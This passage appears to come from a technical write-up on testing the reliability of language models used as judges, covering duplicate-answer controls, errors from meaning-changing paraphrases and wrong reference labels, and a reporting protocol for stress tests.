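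Qwen2.5-32B passed the control under both neutral and strict instructions, with no preference in any of the 102 pairs of duplicates under either. The duplicates did not reveal a difference that appeared when the researchers gave the model 204 comparisons between a better and a worse answer from RewardBench 2. Under neutral instructions, it chose the better answer 168 times, chose the worse one 35 times and called one tie. Strict instructions reduced the wrong choices to 16, but the ties rose to 67 and the correct choices fell to 120.

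With neutral instructions, gpt-oss-120b preferred one of the duplicates in 2 of 102 pairs (2%). The upper bound on the true rate is 6.0%, above the 5% limit the researchers had set. The test was too small to rule out a true rate above 5%, but it doesn't show that the rate is that high.

Pooling different inputs can make either test misleading. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B chose a winner in 80 of 120 pairs of identical answers. All 80 were pairs of empty answers or blank spaces, and it called a tie in all 40 pairs of ordinary text. The 67% failure rate therefore reflects how many blank answers the researchers included. In a larger test, a Qwen3.5 judge under strict instructions chose the better answer in about 80% of comparisons, enough to pass, but in only 38% of comparisons on tasks that required following precise instructions.

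### When the test is wrong

A paraphrase that changes the meaning makes a good judge look unstable. Suppose two judges each change their verdict after 2% of harmless edits, and one notices 90% of real changes while the other notices 10%. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless edits change the meaning, the measured flip rates are

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 90% = 10.8%

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

The better judge now seems almost four times as unstable as the other.

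Chen and colleagues had this problem when they asked a language model to pad sentences without changing their claims. The model added phrases that the evidence didn't support, such as "as is often observed". Most annotators thought the claim had changed in 67% of a batch of 46 padded sentences. Three revisions of the prompt didn't solve the problem, but an automatic filter for such phrases reduced the figure to 11%. The annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes the claim, so the researchers left these edits out of the results.

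Conversely, only 246 of the 288 edits meant to change a claim did so, according to most annotators. A judge that kept its verdict on the other 42 may well have been right.

Code allows a stronger check. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* includes 96 programming tasks written to have a limited range of inputs. For each task, the researchers ran two differently written correct programs on every allowed input to confirm that they gave the same results. Three judges correctly called a tie every time. The researchers left out a similar test with ordinary text because nobody had independently confirmed that the answers were equivalent.

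Wrong reference labels can account for most of the apparent failures of a good judge. If a judge is right on 98% of yes-or-no questions and 5% of the labels are wrong, independently of the judge's errors, the judge disagrees with

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.8%

of the labels. In 4.9 of those 6.8 points, or about 72% of the disagreements, the judge is right and the label is wrong. Checking the disagreements by hand will expose these cases. It won't expose cases where the judge and the label are wrong in the same way, so people should check some of the agreements too.

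Such shared mistakes are especially likely when another language model provides the reference. The model Chen and colleagues used to check their edits detected only 24% of the scope edits and 9% of the strength edits. An earlier version of their sensitivity test included an edit only if this model classified the edited claim as stronger, and the model rejected all 12 verified strength edits. This filter would have kept only the changes that a language model could already detect, making the judges look far more sensitive than they are.

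### A protocol for stress tests

Before running a test, the developer should fix the judge, its instructions and rubric, the temperature, the cut-off between verdicts, and the program that reads the judge's output. The developer should also fix which company serves the model, because the same model name can refer to versions with different levels of compression. One audit in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* had to discard a judge's results because 34% of its replies had formatting that the program didn't accept. The developer should also decide in advance what counts as a failure and how many variants to try.

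Each test should then vary one thing:

| What the judge reads | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The same input again | same verdict | random variation |
| Two identical answers | tie | a preference with no basis |
| A reworded answer | same verdict | reliance on wording |
| An answer with a confirmed error | lower score or failed criterion | low sensitivity |
| Reworded instructions | same verdict | dependence on the prompt |

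People who don't know which version is the original should check a sample of the edits. Running a different judge on the same inputs tests the judge itself, and people or known answers should settle any disagreements.

Every version, including the original, needs at least two runs. Running 300 answers twice in five versions each (the original, three rewordings and one damaged version) takes 3,000 judge calls. If some answers share a question, the confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions. For reworded instructions, nine phrasings on a smaller set of answers would be more informative than three on the full set.

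The report should give counts as well as percentages, separate rates for each kind of edit and task, the direction of the flips, and the number of unreadable outputs. If it includes a worst-of-many rate, it should also give the number of attempts and the average rate per attempt. If the judge is used in training, the report should list the credits the judge wrongly gave on each criterion. Here is a made-up example: "One rewording flipped 21 of 300 verdicts, 14 from fail to pass and 7 from pass to fail. Rerunning the judge on the original wording flipped 9. Reviewers found that 4 of 100 sampled rewordings had changed the meaning." In this example, rewording added about four percentage points to the flip rate, and faulty rewordings could account for much of the increase.
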